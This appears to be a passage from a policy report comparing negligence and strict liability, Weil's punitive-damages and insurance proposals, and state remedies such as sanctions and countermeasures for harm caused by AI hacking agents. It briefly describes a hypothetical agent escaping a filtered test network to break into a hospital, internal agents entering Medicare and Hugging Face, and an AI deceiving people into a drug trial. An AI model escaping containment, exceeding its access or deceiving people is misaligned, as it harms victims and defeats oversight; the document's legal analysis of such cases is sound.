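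Most claims would therefore depend on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A company pays under negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Kahn compares strict liability to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable if the tiger hurts anyone.

Suppose a developer tests a hacking agent on a network whose only link to the outside is filtered. The agent escapes through an unknown flaw in the filter and breaks into a hospital's booking system. The hospital spends $2 million on investigators and replacement equipment. Assume the law allows compensation for such losses.

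| What the court finds | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer took reasonable care | The hospital bears the $2 million | The developer pays $2 million |
| The developer ignored two earlier alerts | The developer pays $2 million | The developer pays $2 million |
| The developer ignored the alerts, but the hospital was 20 percent to blame for running outdated software | The developer usually pays $1.6 million | The developer pays $1.6 million if the law counts the victim's fault, otherwise $2 million |

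Negligence and strict liability differ most when the developer was careful. But even when the developer was careless, the hospital would have a much easier case under strict liability. To prove negligence, the hospital would have to show what a reasonable laboratory would have done, in a field with few settled standards, and would have to rely on the developer's own records. Under strict liability, it would only have to show whose agent attacked it and what damage the agent did.

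A negligence rule also gives companies a mixed incentive to study their own risks. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defence. But a document showing that staff knew about a danger and carried on would help the hospital's lawyers. A company that is liable whether or not it was careless has less reason to avoid studying its risks.

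The assumption about the hospital's loss may not hold. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants them to treat advanced AI the same way. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss in negligence cases too. A water utility with burnt-out pumps would have a fairly good claim under either rule, but the hospital might recover only part of its bill, or nothing. A legislature could remove the obstacle by listing investigation and recovery costs as damage.

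### Proposals to close the gaps

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. One gap concerns product liability, the law on defective goods. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment and open-source release among the limits on its scope. Internal deployment matters for a red line on hacking because the agents that entered Medicare and Hugging Face were internal agents that OpenAI had not sold.

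California's AB 316 closes a smaller gap by stopping defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that this is not strict liability, since the victim still has to prove that the AI caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning nonprofit, has drafted a model bill for American states that goes much further. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and makes the developer strictly liable, but only for "catastrophic harm", so it presumably would not have helped Australia.

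The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has made the most detailed case for liability. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, October 2026) proposed three changes to make companies liable for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. His earlier article, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), recommended strict liability, punitive damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance.

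Weil prefers strict liability partly because it rewards safety research. A reasonable-care standard requires a company to adopt well-established precautions, but a company that must pay for every accident also gains from inventing better precautions.

The punitive damages address a different problem. If an AI caused a trillion-dollar disaster, its developer would go bankrupt and pay only a fraction, so the threat of compensation would not deter it enough. Weil would therefore charge for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

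Expected harm = 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Divided among the 100 victims, that is $20 million each on top of the $100,000.

The sum is only as accurate as the jury's estimate of the probability. If the chance were 0.02 percent, the company would owe $200 million instead of $2 billion, and no expert can reliably tell the two probabilities apart. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses before any system has failed. This is fair, but a regulator can revise a rule based on a bad guess, whereas a verdict based on one may destroy the company.

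American courts would also resist, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks legislation could change that requirement. The constitutional limit on the size of awards would be harder to get round. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation.

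Required insurance would give an insurer, which would be more cautious than the developer, a say in whether a model is deployed. The required cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise the money to insure itself could not deploy the model. For hacking, the requirement would have to start before deployment, during training and internal testing.

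Other scholars see a smaller role for lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom Weil was responding, thought liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Kahn adds that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The effect on open-source AI seems the most likely, because a developer would struggle to insure copies it can't monitor or recall.

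Weil also opposes the American nuclear model, which caps what a plant operator pays. A treaty on home states would probably need a cap too, but this is compatible with Weil's view because the treaty could limit what one government owes another while leaving the company fully liable under its own country's law.

Weil concedes that tort law does not solve the problem of enforcement across borders, and suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments. An Australian court could probably enforce a judgment against a company with staff and customers in Australia, but would be unlikely to enforce one against a developer with no assets there unless a court in the developer's country agreed to help. Weil also accepts that private lawsuits would work less well if a government took over AI development.

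### Remedies against a state

A foreign government can usually claim immunity from lawsuits in another country's courts, so the injured state has to act for its citizens. The mildest response is a diplomatic protest. It takes little effort, puts the accusation on record, and makes it harder for the other government to argue later that the victim had accepted what happened.

The injured state can also claim reparation. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and repair the harm by restoring what it can, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising. The articles do not provide for punitive damages, so a government whose agent nearly caused a catastrophe would owe reparation only for the harm the agent actually caused.

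Few such claims would reach a judge. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States, China and Russia have not accepted its general jurisdiction. Unless a red-line treaty sent disputes to a court or tribunal, victim states would have to negotiate, as Canada did over Cosmos 954.

Sanctions are often easier to impose because a state can expel diplomats, refuse visas or restrict trade without proving that the other state acted unlawfully, as long as it breaks no obligation of its own. The EU created a sanctions programme for cyberattacks in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against six people and three organisations, including a Russian military intelligence unit it linked to NotPetya. The EU says that sanctioning a person or organisation is separate from holding a state responsible. Sanctions therefore suit covert operations, where investigators may know who did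 the hacking but lack proof that a state ordered it. But they have little effect on an intelligence officer who never planned to travel to the EU.

Countermeasures are stronger. They are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disabling another state's servers, and the earlier wrongful act makes them lawful. The commission's articles attach several conditions:

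- The target must be a state that is responsible for an internationally wrongful act. A victim that accuses the wrong state breaks the law itself, even if it acted in good faith.
- The purpose must be to make that state comply, including by paying compensation, and not to punish it. The effects should be reversible where possible.
- The victim must first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
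- The response must be proportionate to the injury. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The victim must stop once the other state has complied.

The conditions for responding suit a slow dispute better than an attack by an AI agent, which may finish within hours, before the victim has identified anyone to notify. Britain says a victim does not always have to give notice before responding to a covert cyber operation. Responding quickly also raises the risk of hitting the wrong state, particularly if the real attacker used a commercial model and rented servers in a third country.

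Smaller victims may lack the means to respond alone, and governments disagree about whether allies may take countermeasures on their behalf. Estonia has said they may, while France has said they may not. A rule for deploying states could settle that disagreement, and it would make the first condition easier to meet by clearly defining which operations are unlawful.

### When the company is at fault and its home state is not

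If a private developer's agent breaks into a foreign hospital by accident, and the home state supervised the company properly, no state has committed a wrongful act, so the hospital's government may not take countermeasures against the home state. It also cannot justify entering the company's servers as a countermeasure against the company, because countermeasures are a remedy between states.

Under its own law, a state can block the agent's traffic, fine the company, or ban the company's products. It can also prosecute the company if its criminal law allows. These steps could conflict with a trade agreement, although most such agreements have exceptions for security.

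The position changes if the agent is still active and the home state refuses to help. The victim can tell the home state about the attack and ask it to have the agent shut down. If the home state could easily do so but does nothing, it may breach its duty of due diligence, and the victim could then take countermeasures in response to that failure. But the United States does not accept that this duty is binding, so it would consider it unlawful for a victim to disable American servers on this basis.

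International law also allows a plea of necessity, which does not depend on anyone being at fault. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided it does not seriously harm another state's essential interests and did not help create the danger. A government might use this plea to justify disabling a foreign server that an agent was using to shut down the country's power grid. It could not have used the plea over the Medicare portal. A state that relies on necessity may still have to pay for the damage it causes.

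A developer rule would change the legal position between the two governments only if the treaty also obliged home states to enforce it. The home-state rule in the illustrative text would change it directly. An accident would still not be the home state's wrongful act, but refusing to warn the victim or pay for the damage would be, and the victim could then take proportionate countermeasures. Under that rule, Australia could have threatened countermeasures to recover its costs after the Medicare breach, though an Australian government might not be willing to retaliate against its main ally over a bill for staff time.
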